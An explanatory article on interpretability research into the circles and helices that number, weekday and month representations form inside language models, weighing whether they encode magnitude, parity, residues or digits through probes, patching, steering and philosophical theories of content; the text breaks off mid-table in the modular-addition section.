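# What the number circles and helices in language models represent: size, parity, residues or several variables

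## How numbers, days and months form circles and helices inside models

Number circles and helices are geometric patterns in the internal states of neural networks. A language model turns each number into a long list of values, which researchers can treat as a point in a space of many dimensions. Viewed from a suitable angle, the points for 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on often lie around a circle or along a helix, a corkscrew curve that goes round while it climbs. The days of the week form a circle too, as do the months of the year. Researchers study these patterns as part of mechanistic interpretability, which examines how a trained network's internal parts produce its outputs. Arithmetic suits this work because researchers know every correct digit and remainder in advance. The existence of these curves is fairly uncontroversial, but researchers disagree about what a position on one represents: a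 number's size, its last digit, whether it is odd or even, or several of these together.

### From text to points in space

Most of the models are transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer works on tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. Short numbers often get a token each. Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model from Meta with eight billion adjustable parameters, has one for every whole number from 0 to 999. For each token the model looks up an embedding, a list of values (4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B) that stays the same wherever the token occurs. The embeddings of 7 and 8 start out random, so any resemblance between them comes from training.

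The lists then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in this model, and each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so that in "6 + 8 =" the state at the equals sign can come to depend on the 6 and the 8. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each token's state separately and consists of thousands of neurons. In the standard design a neuron takes a weighted sum of the incoming entries, passes it through a nonlinear function, and multiplies a fixed list of its own by the result. Both parts add their output to the state they received:

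h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

This running sum is the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes it as a shared channel through which all the parts exchange information. After the last layer, the model converts the state at the final token into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest score is the model's most likely next token.

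An activation is the list of values that the network holds at one layer for one token. A list of 4,096 values is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, where distances and angles work as they do on paper. People can't visualize that many dimensions, so researchers project the points onto two or three directions. A standard method, principal component analysis (PCA), picks the directions along which the points spread out most. A circle that appears in such a projection takes up only two of the thousands of dimensions, so the rest can hold other information.

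### A circle of period 10, and how it becomes a helix

The basic component of these circles and helices is a pair of functions, cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T), known as a Fourier feature of period T. With the cosine as the horizontal coordinate and the sine as the vertical one, each number n lies on a circle of radius 1 at an angle of 360·n/T degrees. When T = 10, adding 1 to n turns the point by 36 degrees, so the numbers 0 to 9 occupy ten evenly spaced positions. 10 and 20 then land on the same point as 0, and 11 lands on the same point as 1.

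A helix needs one more coordinate, which grows in proportion to n. The table uses n/10 as the height.

| n | Angle | cos(2πn/10) | sin(2πn/10) | Height n/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 36° | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 180° | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 252° | −0.31 | −0.95 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 360° | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 17 | 612° | −0.31 | −0.95 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 720° | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The numbers 7 and 17 share a point on the circle, but on the helix 17 is directly above 7, and the numbers from 0 to 20 make two full turns. How close two numbers are on the helix depends on how steeply it rises. If the height of n is n/10, the distance from 0 to 10 is 1 and the distance from 0 to 5 is about 2.06, so 10 is closer to 0 than 5 is. If the height is n/2, those distances become 5 and about 3.2, so 5 is closer.

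Other periods sort the numbers differently. A period of 2 gives only two positions, one for even numbers and one for odd, because sin(πn) is zero at every whole number. A period of 5 gives five positions, and a period of 100 spreads the numbers from 0 to 99 once around the circle. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an article from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives the example of 17, which sits at 1 on the period-2 circle, 2 on the period-5 circle, 7 on the period-10 circle and 17 on the period-100 circle. These positions are its residues, the remainders when 17 is divided by each period. It is an open question why a model keeps the small circles when the period-100 circle already separates all hundred numbers. Goodfire guesses that large circles are imprecise and that the small ones make up for this. On the period-100 circle, 16, 17 and 18 nearly touch, but parity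 (whether a number is odd or even) distinguishes 17 from its neighbours.

The full number helix combines all four circles with a single linear component. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, write it as

helix(n) = C · B(n), where B(n) = [n, cos(2πn/2), sin(2πn/2), …, cos(2πn/100), sin(2πn/100)].

B(n) has nine entries, one linear and two for each period. The matrix C maps them into the activation space, which determines the size and orientation of each circle. The full curve has too many dimensions to draw, so published pictures show one circle at a time and plot the linear component separately.

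### Where researchers have found the curves

The clearest case is a small network trained on a single task. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers on addition mod 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Each number enters as a single symbol rather than as digits. The network first memorises the sums in its training set and only much later starts to get unseen sums right, a delayed jump called grokking. After grokking, the embedding of a number n contains the cosine and sine of the angle 2πkn/113 for a handful of whole numbers k, and each k places the numbers on a circle. Later parts of the network combine the angles for the two inputs into the angle for their sum. Because 113 is prime, no two of the 113 numbers share a position on any of these circles, whereas a circle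 of period 10 puts 7 and 17 in the same place.

Language models trained on ordinary text, rather than on one narrow task, also show periodic structure in their number tokens. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 to GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have six to eight billion parameters. They chose 2, 5 and 10 because the activations had strong peaks at those periods, and 100 partly because it was also prominent and partly because people write numbers in base 10. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found peaks at 2, 5 and 10 in the embeddings of systems ranging from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, and in older word embeddings that are not language models. The same peaks appear in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text.

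*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B with sparse autoencoders, tools that break activations into sums of a few learned directions. Some clusters of directions contained the seven days, or the twelve months, in calendar order around a ring. The paper also studied prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", which amount to addition mod 7, and "Four months from January is", which amount to addition mod 12. If Monday is 0, the matching Fourier feature for days has period 7, which puts neighbouring days about 51 degrees apart and Sunday next to Monday.

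### Probes, patches, ablations and steering

A probe is a simple model that predicts some property from activations. To probe for the last digit, a researcher fits a linear classifier with ten outputs to the embeddings of most of the numbers from 0 to 999, then tests it on the rest. Success shows that a simple formula can extract the digit from the embeddings, but not that the model uses it. As Barez and colleagues point out, an activation can contain information from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and a probe can also succeed by detecting a different property that correlates with the target. One safeguard is to fit the same probe to random labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its score on the real labels reflects the probe's flexibility.

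In activation patching, a researcher changes a model's internal activations and observes the effect on its output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher saves an activation from the Louvre run, then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt and replaces the matching activation with the saved one. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that activation carries information about the landmark that later layers use. Copying an activation from a working run into a corrupted one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can disagree, for instance when two parts of the network each perform the same function. A researcher can also patch in a computed substitute, such as the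 point on a fitted helix where a number should lie.

A patch transfers every difference between the two runs at that spot. If researchers replace the activation for 3 in "3 + 4 =" with the one for 8 and the answer changes from 7 to 12, they have shown that the activation affects the answer. But 3 and 8 differ in size, parity and last digit, so this result doesn't show which of these differences changed the answer.

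Ablation removes part of a model's internal activity and checks whether performance drops. The crudest version sets an activation to zero, and a gentler one replaces it with its average over many inputs. Ablation can also remove a single direction w from an activation h by subtracting (h·w / w·w)·w. When Nanda and colleagues removed the main frequencies from their small network, its performance fell to chance, which is good evidence that the network depended on them. A null result is harder to interpret, because the model may have used a second copy of the information stored elsewhere.

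Steering deliberately changes a model's activations. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) use the question "What is four months after March?" March is month 3, so the sum is 7 and the answer is July. They rotate the model's Fourier features to the angles for 6 and check whether the answer becomes June. If it does, those directions influence the answer. It remains unknown how the change affects the later layers, and it may act through a mechanism that the model never uses on ordinary text.

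The effect of steering also depends on the path the activation takes. The most common method adds a fixed vector, which moves the activation in a straight line. On a period-10 circle, the straight line from 0 to 5 runs through the centre, where no number lies. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares steering in a straight line with steering along the curve and finds that the straight path produces unnatural mixtures of outputs along the way.

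A probe can read a circle even when steering it has little effect on the model's answer. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), a probe could read a period-10 feature of a count near the end of every model tested, but rotating that feature almost never changed the answer.

### What a good fit leaves open

All of these curves depend on labels that people supply. To fit the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave the regression the number behind each activation, and it found the matrix C that best mapped B(n) to the activations. Engels and colleagues fitted their weekday probe to the cosine and sine of each day's known place in the week. Their sparse autoencoders had no such labels, but the researchers still needed the names of the days to recognise the ring as a week. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, describe how a smooth weekday ring is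 made by averaging the activations for each day and drawing a closed curve through the seven averages in calendar order. The parts of the curve between those averages are interpolated.

A good fit therefore shows that activations vary regularly with n, but many other properties also vary with n, and the regression cannot separate them. For example, each number from 0 to 9 is the same as its last digit, so a ring of those ten points could equally well represent the number or the last digit. In calculations, a curve could also represent an intermediate result. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, give the example of 23 × 17 = 391, where the final 1 comes from 3 × 7 = 21. A curve that seems to represent the last digit of the answer may instead represent the partial product 21. They therefore distinguish four claims: that a concept is decodable, that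 the activations form a particular shape, that the shape represents this concept and not a related one, and that the output depends on it.

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal state that carries the content, from the content itself, which is what that state is about. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) object in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the word "feature" is used for both. The circle or helix is a vehicle, and a fit can describe its shape precisely without settling its content. What the model represents by a position on the curve may differ from the label a person has given that point, and it may also differ between a grokked network, the number tokens in Llama and the days of the week.

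## List the readings and decide what would make one correct

At least eight readings fit the circles and helices well enough to be worth testing. The simplest is magnitude, in which the position of 17 stands for its size, so 17 belongs near 18 and far from 117. On the parity reading, the position stands only for the fact that 17 is odd. The position could also stand for a remainder, such as the residue mod 10, which is 7 for 17, 67 and 117, or the residue mod 100, which is 17 for 17 and 117 but 67 for 67. On the decimal-digit reading, the position stands for the digits of the written number, with a 1 in the tens place and a 7 in the units place.

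Other readings concern how the circles relate to each other. They may be separate variables that all come from the same number but that later layers read independently. Or they may form a redundant code for one number, as the two hands of a clock show one time. The exact position of the hour hand already determines the minutes, and the minute hand only makes them easier to see. On a deflationary reading, the periodic pattern only reflects text statistics. People write 20 and 50 more often than 21 and 53, so an activation that reflects only how common each number is can still show a period of 10.

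Four numbers bring out most of the differences. Each cell gives the residue, with the angle on the circle in brackets.

| n | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Linear component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 (180°) | 2 (144°) | 7 (252°) | 17 (61.2°) | 17 |
| 18 | 0 (0°) | 3 (216°) | 8 (288°) | 18 (64.8°) | 18 |
| 67 | 1 (180°) | 2 (144°) | 7 (252°) | 67 (241.2°) | 67 |
| 117 | 1 (180°) | 2 (144°) | 7 (252°) | 17 (61.2°) | 117 |

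The numbers 17 and 117 share a position on all four circles, and only the linear component separates them. The same is true of any two numbers that differ by a multiple of 100, and of no others, because 100 is the least common multiple of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The numbers 17 and 67 coincide on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 but are opposite each other on the period-100 circle. The numbers 17 and 18 differ on all three smaller circles but are only 3.6 degrees apart on the period-100 circle. An experimenter can therefore replace 17 with 67 to change the number's size while keeping its parity and last digit, or with 117 to keep its position on the period-100 circle as well.

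| Reading | Value for 17 | Which of 18, 67 and 117 share it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 17 | None, though 18 is closest | 99 lies next to 0 |
| Parity | Odd | 67 and 117 | The feature separates 17 from 19 |
| Residue mod 10 | 7 | 67 and 117 | The feature follows the written last digit where the two differ |
| Residue mod 100 | 17 | 117 | The feature separates 17 from 117 |
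| Decimal digits | Tens 1, units 7 | None in full; 67 and 117 share the 7 | The feature appears for numbers that nobody wrote in decimal |
| Several separate variables | Odd, 2, 7 and 17 | Depends on the variable | Changing one circle changes the answers to unrelated questions |
| One number in a redundant code | 17 | None, if the code includes the linear component | Changing one circle changes only one kind of answer |
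| Trace of text statistics | How common "17" is | Any number that is equally common | Later layers use the feature to calculate |

### Where the readings coincide

Readings are coextensive on a set of cases if they agree on every case in it. More experiments on those cases won't help us choose between them.

On the numbers 0 to 99, a probe that recovers magnitude also recovers residue mod 100, because every number in that range is its own residue. The two readings still differ in which numbers are neighbours. On a circle of radius 1 and period 100, the straight-line distance between two numbers that are d apart is 2·sin(πd/100). This distance is 0.06 for 0 and 1, 2 for 0 and 50, and 0.06 for 0 and 99, whereas 0 and 99 are the farthest apart on a number line. Up to d = 50, distances on the circle grow with d, as they do on a line, so a study that used only the numbers 0 to 50 would find the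 same order of distances under both readings. Kantamneni and Tegmark express caution about low-frequency Fourier components in general, and the similarity between half a turn of a long-period circle and a size scale is a good reason for it.

The readings also differ on whether 100 returns to the position of 0 or lies further out. Data from 0 to 99 cannot settle this, much as the philosopher Saul Kripke argued that any finite list of sums fits more than one rule. The readings are compatible, since a helix can represent both the remainder and the size. A model could also keep only the remainder in some tasks. This may be why Feucht and colleagues find that an intervention for 14 also makes 114 more likely.

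Residue mod 10 determines both parity and residue mod 5. If n = 10q + r, then 10q is a multiple of both 2 and 5, so n and r leave the same remainder when divided by either. Conversely, parity and residue mod 5 together determine residue mod 10. For example, 7 is the only digit that is odd and leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5. A model with a perfect period-10 circle therefore gains no information from circles of period 2 and 5, but those circles do make parity and residue mod 5 more accessible.

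The ten residues sit at the corners of a regular decagon, with even and odd corners alternating. A linear probe for parity draws one straight line and labels one side even and the other odd. No line can put all five even corners on one side and all five odd corners on the other. If one did, the average of the even corners and the average of the odd corners would lie on opposite sides of it, but both averages are the centre of the decagon. A line can label at most six of the ten corners correctly, for instance by cutting off 0 alone and labelling the other nine odd.

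Residue mod 5 fails for a similar reason. Digits with the same residue, such as 2 and 7, lie at opposite corners. If the region that a linear classifier assigns to a class contains two points, it also contains the straight line between them. A classifier that put both 2 and 7 in the right class would therefore have to put the centre in that class too. The centre can belong to only one class, so the classifier can place both digits correctly in at most one of the five pairs. A linear classifier can still identify the last digit itself, since a straight line can separate any single corner from the other nine.

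A period-2 feature makes parity easy to read, because a threshold at zero on its one coordinate, cos(πn), separates even from odd. A period-5 feature does the same for residue mod 5 by placing the five classes at the corners of a pentagon. A network could also compute parity from the period-10 circle, but this takes more computation. If c is the cosine coordinate on that circle, then cos(πn) = 16c⁵ − 20c³ + 5c, a fifth-degree polynomial, while a neuron starts from a weighted sum. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, a review of how several fields understand representation, distinguish the information a state carries from the format it is in. Their example is the retina, whose signals contain an object's identity but need a lot of further processing to extract it. The period-10 circle similarly contains parity in a form that needs further processing.

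The last digit and the residue mod 10 are harder to distinguish, because for whole numbers from 0 up, written in decimal, both are the r in n = 10q + r. They can differ in other notations. Seventeen has residue 7, but in binary it is 10001, which ends in 1, and in Roman numerals it is XVII, which has no digits. They can also differ for negative numbers in decimal. For example, −3 ends in 3, but its residue is 7, because −3 = −10 + 7. Inputs that aren't numerals help too. August is the eighth month, but the word "August" contains no digits. A model might still translate "August" into the numeral 8 internally, so the cleanest cases are tasks where neither the prompt nor the answer contains a decimal numeral.

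Under both the text-statistics reading and the residue readings, the activations should show peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, so finding the peaks does not help to decide between them. Fu and colleagues prove that a peak at period T means the averages of the T residue classes differ, but that the classes may still overlap so much that no linear probe can separate them. Their proof uses embeddings of the form e(n) = A·r + B·m, where r is the residue of n and m counts the full blocks of T before it. For example, if T = 10, A = B = 1 and n runs from 0 to 99, then e(n) is the sum of the two digits. Numbers that end in 7 average 11.5 and numbers that end in 6 average 10.5, a pattern of period 10. But 17, 26 and 35 all get the value 8, so nothing can recover their last digits from e(n).

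The text-statistics reading competes with the others only if it means that the periodic pattern is a by-product of frequency and that no later computation depends on it. In a wider sense, everything a language model learns is a trace of text statistics, including the capital of France. Well-separated residue classes count against the narrow reading, and evidence that later layers calculate with them would refute it.

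### Setting one circle against another

On ordinary inputs the circles are always consistent, because they all come from the same number, so these inputs can't show whether later layers treat the circles as several variables or as one number. To tell, we can make the circles inconsistent, for example by changing only the period-2 feature in the activation for 17 from odd to even. No whole number is both even and 7 mod 10, so the result is like a clock with its hour hand exactly on 3 and its minute hand on 6.

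The steering method of Feucht and colleagues contains the necessary tool. For each period T they use probes to read the current sine and cosine coordinates, s and c, from an activation h. They compute the radius r = √(s² + c²) and then move the point to the angle θ = 2πn′/T that belongs to a target number n′:

h ← h + (αr·sin θ − s)·w_sin + (αr·cos θ − c)·w_cos

Here w_sin and w_cos are the directions of the two probes, and α sets the strength of the push. Feucht and colleagues gave every circle the same target. A conflicting-circles test gives the circles different targets, such as 18 for period 2 and 17 for periods 5, 10 and 100. The experimenter then asks whether the number in the altered state is odd or even and what its last digit is.

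If the circles are separate variables, each with its own effect, the answers should be "even" and "7". A redundant code for one number leads to a different result, which a simple model makes precise. Suppose later layers settle on the number m that best matches all the circles together, by maximising

score(m) = Σ a_T · cos(2π(m − n_T)/T),

where n_T is the target on the circle of period T and a_T is how strongly that circle counts. With equal weights, 17 scores −1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 2. Both 16 and 18 score about 1 + 0.31 + 0.81 + 1.00 = 3.12, which is the highest score available. The model should then answer "even" and "6" or "8", even though the experimenter never touched the period-10 circle. If the period-2 feature counts for less than about 0.44 times as much as each of the others, 17 wins and the answers stay "odd" and "7". Either way the two answers describe a number that exists.

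The reverse change is a useful check. If the variables are separate, moving the period-5 and period-10 circles to 18 while leaving the period-2 circle at 17 should produce "odd" and "8". A control that moves all the circles to 18 together is also useful, because if the method fails there, we can't use it to interpret a conflict between circles. It is also better to have the model calculate the number, for example from 8 + 9, than to print it in the prompt, where the model can retrieve it again.

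Several things can spoil the result. If the probe directions for two periods overlap, changing one circle also moves the other, so an imprecise edit may look like evidence of a single integrated number. A conflicting activation is unlike anything in the network's training, so a confused answer may only mean that the calculation broke down. Strong interventions make this worse, and Feucht and colleagues needed α = 10 even with consistent targets. Restricting the output to one number token is also a poor choice, because the model must then give a single answer whatever its internal state.

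Separate effects would also fit a second description, in which the circles form a redundant code and each later component reads the circle that is easiest for it to use. A component used for odd-or-even questions would read the period 2 circle, and one that produces last digits would read the period 10 circle. But the circles would then be separate variables for those components. Whether a state holds one variable or several may therefore depend on which later component is considered, and the answer may change between layers. For example, Feucht and colleagues found separate groups of neurons for different periods, but this leaves open whether later layers recombine the results.

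### What makes a reading correct

Experiments measure correlations, effects and errors. Concluding from these that a state represents parity also requires a standard for when such a claim is true, which philosophers call a theory of content. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, finds that many such theories rest on one or both of two principles. Under an information principle, a state represents what it correlates with in the relevant conditions. Under a use principle, it represents what the processing and behaviour it drives are directed at.

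Information is the easier of the two to measure, but it does little to help decide between parity and last digit. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defines it as mutual information, I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), the amount by which knowing Y reduces the uncertainty H about X. If all ten last digits are equally common, the uncertainty about the last digit is log₂10, or about 3.32 bits. A state that carries the last digit also carries the full bit of parity, and a state that carries only parity still carries one of the 3.32 bits of the last digit, since it narrows ten candidates to five. Yetman's condition only requires more than zero information, so both states meet it for both contents. Baker and colleagues describe the same problem in neuroscience, where, if correlation were enough, one cell in the visual cortex could represent an edge in the image, the boundary of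 an object and a piece of texture all at once.

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, makes the information condition testable by saying that a pattern of activations bears information about a property if a probe can predict the property on new inputs. Harding adds that a single activation carries information only relative to some way of decoding it. This partly separates parity from last digit. A linear probe on a period-10 circle alone can recover the last digit fully but hardly any parity. A linear probe on a period-2 feature can recover parity fully but can identify at most two of the ten last digits correctly.

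The use condition requires more than decodability. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) also distinguishes the two. Yetman explains why with a map of Toronto, which carries information about the streets but also about which inks the printer had in stock. Someone navigating with the map uses only the information about the streets, so the map represents only the streets. On the text-statistics reading, the periodic pattern in number embeddings is like the ink, in that it carries information the model doesn't use.

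Harding proposes a strict form of ablation to test whether a model uses information about a property. The ablation must reduce the information that every plausible probe can read about that property and leave the activation otherwise unchanged. The second requirement is hard to meet because one activation can carry information about many properties. For parity and the last digit it is impossible, since removing all information about parity also removes one bit of information about the last digit. It becomes possible if we count only the information that linear probes can read. After the period-2 direction is deleted, a linear probe can no longer read parity but can still read the last digit from the period-10 circle. If the model then fails on odd-or-even questions and still gets last digits right, it was using that direction to tell odd from even.

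Even that result fits more than one description. "The number is odd" and "the last digit is 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9" pick out the same decimal numerals. A use test can show that later layers distinguish two classes rather than ten, but not which of two equivalent descriptions of those classes is right. Chalmers notes that theories based on use often leave this sort of indeterminacy.

Harding's remaining condition is that a state must be able, in principle, to misrepresent. The motivating example is the language model BERT, which wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. One possible explanation is that BERT represents "waltzes" as a verb, which works only if an internal state can be wrong about a word. Harding calls a state incorrect if it leads later parts of the system to process the input as though it had a property it lacks.

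For numbers, this means looking at the pattern of mistakes. Suppose the period-2 feature for 17 flips to even. If the model now calls 17 even but still gives its last digit as 7, the error concerns parity. If it starts to give sums that are off by one, such as 16 or 18 instead of 17, the model is using the false state as part of a digit. A pure correlation standard can't distinguish these errors, because a state that represents whatever it correlates with can't be wrong.

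Chalmers, however, doubts that this condition helps to determine content. The possibility of error looks more like a requirement on any good theory of content than like one of the facts that give a state its content. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which proposes conditions for crediting language models with beliefs, also finds the condition redundant for its purposes, and Yetman's list of sufficient conditions omits it. Chalmers seems right. Under suitable descriptions, the period-2 feature could be wrong about parity and could also be wrong about the last digit, so the mere possibility of error favours neither reading. Actual errors are still good evidence, but only because they show how later layers use the state.

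Philosophers have argued over ties of this kind for decades, mostly using the example of a frog. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, which in its natural habitat are usually flies. Its brain goes into a certain state just before it snaps. That state could represent a fly, or food, or a small, dark, moving thing. What counts as a mistake depends on which of these it represents. A frog that snaps at a drifting speck of dirt has made a mistake if the state means "fly", but not if it means "small, dark and moving". *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* calls the general problem indeterminacy, which a theory of content suffers from if it warrants several contents where science and common sense warrant one.

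Teleosemantic theories hold that what a state represents depends on its function, and that its function is what selection kept it for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* covers Jerry Fodor's objection and the standard reply. Fodor argued that if flies and small dark moving things always came together, snapping at one was as useful to a frog as snapping at the other, so selection could not have favoured one description over the other. The reply is that selection works through causes. Hearts both pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals survive, so pumping is their function.

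This reply doesn't settle the frog case, because both properties played a causal role. Frogs got fed by detecting small, dark, moving things. Theorists therefore identify the content with different parts of this causal chain. Karen Neander takes the content to be what the frog's visual system evolved to respond to. That system isn't sensitive to nutrients, so the content is something small, dark and moving. Ruth Millikan looks at the systems that use the state and asks what had to be true for them to do their job, which suggests that the content is food.

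Training may give a neural network's states functions, even though the network has no evolutionary past. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, draw on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who holds that states can acquire functions through learning if they come to play a stable part in successful behaviour. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, use a fictional credit-scoring program to illustrate how much training could matter. With other training data, the same initial network could have ended up rating people's political affiliation or predicting their favourite films.

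Training rewarded the small modular-addition networks only for correct remainders, but a language model's training history is much messier. Its period-2 feature may have survived training because it helped to predict the words "odd" and "even", to complete sums, or both. On Neander's approach, the feature's content depends on what the network was sensitive to, which doesn't decide between parity and digits for a model like Llama. Since "17" is a single token, the model has no access to the 7 inside it and must have learned both the last digit and the oddness of 17 from context. On Millikan's approach, the content depends on what must be true for later layers to work properly. For layers that answer odd-or-even questions, the number must be odd, and for layers that complete sums, the last digit must be right. One feature may then have two contents, one for each group of layers. Researchers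 could test the historical claims by retraining a model on text with either the sums or the talk of odd and even numbers removed, and checking whether the feature still develops.

Another family of theories, which Williams and colleagues recommend to interpretability researchers as an alternative, is based on structural correspondence. A map represents a city because relations between points on the map match relations between places. On a period-10 circle, a turn of 36 degrees matches the addition of 1, including the step from 9 back to 0, and successive turns combine as additions do. This favours residues over digits treated as ten arbitrary symbols, since nothing about the symbols puts 9 beside 0. It also clearly separates parity from last digit, because a feature with only two positions can match the arithmetic of odd and even, where odd plus odd makes even, but has too few positions to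 match the arithmetic of ten digits.

But structure also underdetermines content. If we relabel the period-10 circle by multiplying each residue by 3 and keeping the last digit, the point for 7 now stands for 1, yet addition still corresponds to rotation. Multiplying by 7 or 9 works too, so, with the original, four labellings fit the circle's arithmetic equally well. The connection to actual inputs and outputs determines which one is correct. Landau and Keren raise the general form of this objection against studies that find similar structure inside different AI models, arguing that similar structure does not settle why a state has one content and not another.

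### Ties that no test breaks

Many ties between readings can be broken by testing more numbers. Magnitude and residue mod 100 are tied only while researchers stay below 100 and ignore the neighbours of 0. Fodor raised a harder case, the properties of being triangular (having three angles) and being trilateral (having three straight sides). No possible closed figure has one without the other. Last digit and residue mod 10 are related in the same way within ordinary decimal notation. One response in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that two properties with all the same causal powers are one property under two descriptions. This response covers "odd" and "leaves remainder 1 on division by 2", but not last digit and residue mod 10, because those can differ in binary. It therefore remains open which of the two a model represents if it handles only decimal numerals.

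A realist about content thinks there is a fact about what a state represents, regardless of which description people find useful. Some realists hold that a single reading is true even if no experiment on the network can reveal it. This could happen if a strictly historical version of teleosemantics is right, because what a state represents would then depend on its history. Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, an exact physical duplicate of himself that forms by accident in a swamp and so has no history. Similarly, two networks could in principle have identical weights but different training. They would respond identically to every probe and patch, but on a strictly historical theory their circles could represent different things.

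*Living with semantic indeterminacy* (Bergman 2024) defends a more relaxed realism. It calls a theory semantically indeterminate if some representation meets the theory's conditions for two or more contents. Bergman argues that this indeterminacy, usually treated as a defect, may be accurate because the state really does have several candidate contents and no further fact makes one of them the correct one. The theory's conditions still limit the candidates. If later layers use a period-10 circle to produce last digits, "last digit 7" and "residue 7 mod 10" might both be candidates, but "odd" would not be if no later component used the circle to tell odd from even.

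An instrumentalist ascribes content in order to predict, explain and control a system, and thinks there is no further fact for the ascription to get right. On this view, two readings that support the same predictions are equally good, and the choice between them is a matter of convenience. Daniel Dennett comes close to this when he calls the frog's indeterminacy unproblematic. Williams and colleagues are similarly pluralist about how to divide a network into parts, and would judge a division by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. An instrumentalist might speak of the last digit when predicting what a model will print and of the residue when explaining why a rotation performs addition. Bergman's realist could speak in the same two ways, but would add that the circle had both contents before anyone had a use for them.

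## Try the readings on networks trained only on modular addition

The readings are easiest to compare in a small network trained only on addition mod 113, because its circles can serve only one purpose and researchers can run it on all 12,769 possible input pairs. Nanda and colleagues trained theirs on 30% of those pairs and kept the rest for testing. Each example has the form "a b =", and the network predicts the sum at the equals sign. The network has one layer with 512 MLP neurons, and it grokked after around 10,000 passes through the training data.

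### How the network adds

The trained embedding has six frequencies of noticeable strength, and later parts of the network use five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Frequency k places the number a at the angle w·a, where w = 2πk/113, so the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle k times. Nanda and colleagues describe the calculation in four steps.

1. The embedding turns the inputs into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) for each frequency.
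2. Attention and the MLP combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle: cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every candidate answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).
4. The network adds up these cosines over the five frequencies. Each one reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

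Adding 113 to a number rotates it by a whole number of full turns, so adding the angles of two numbers gives the angle of their sum mod 113. At frequency 14, for example, 100 is at 140.2 degrees and 20 is at 172.0 degrees. These add up to 312.2 degrees, the angle of 7, and 100 + 20 is 7 mod 113.

The weights and activations match this description closely. Almost all of the MLP's effect on the logits acts through ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along these directions, the formulas in step 2 explain between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance across input pairs. The sum in step 4 explains 95% of the variance in the logits. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the real logits with that sum, the network's loss, a measure of its error, fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the part of the logits that the sum leaves out was slightly hurting performance.

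Two ablations on the logits also showed that the network's performance depends on all five key frequencies and on nothing else. The first removed one frequency at a time. The loss rose considerably when any of the five key frequencies was removed, but removing any of the other 51 did no harm. The second removed everything except the key frequencies, and the loss fell by 70%.

The ablations matter because periodic structure can exist in a network that fails at the task. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) studied small MLPs trained on modular addition data with many wrong labels. Some of these networks got only 0.40% of sums right, but the phases of their weights (the starting angles of the waves) still added up as the algorithm requires. An idealised network built from those phases got 95.8% right.

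### Neighbours on the frequency-14 circle

At frequency 14, the 113 inputs occupy 113 evenly spaced positions about 3.2 degrees apart, and adding 1 moves a number 14 positions forward. Adding 8 moves it 14 × 8 = 112 positions forward, which is the same as one position back. The nearest neighbours of 0 are therefore 8 and 105, followed by 16 and 97. The number 1 is about 45 degrees from 0, further away than 56 is, and 4 is almost exactly opposite 0.

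A single circle of this kind barely separates numbers that are next to each other on it. If an answer is 8 too high, its cosine at frequency 14 is 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The other frequencies put different numbers next to each other, as the table shows for the same error.

| Frequency | Positions between c and c + 8 | Angle | Cosine for an answer 8 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
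| 14 | 1 | 3.2° | 0.998 |
| 35 | 54 | 172.0° | −0.990 |
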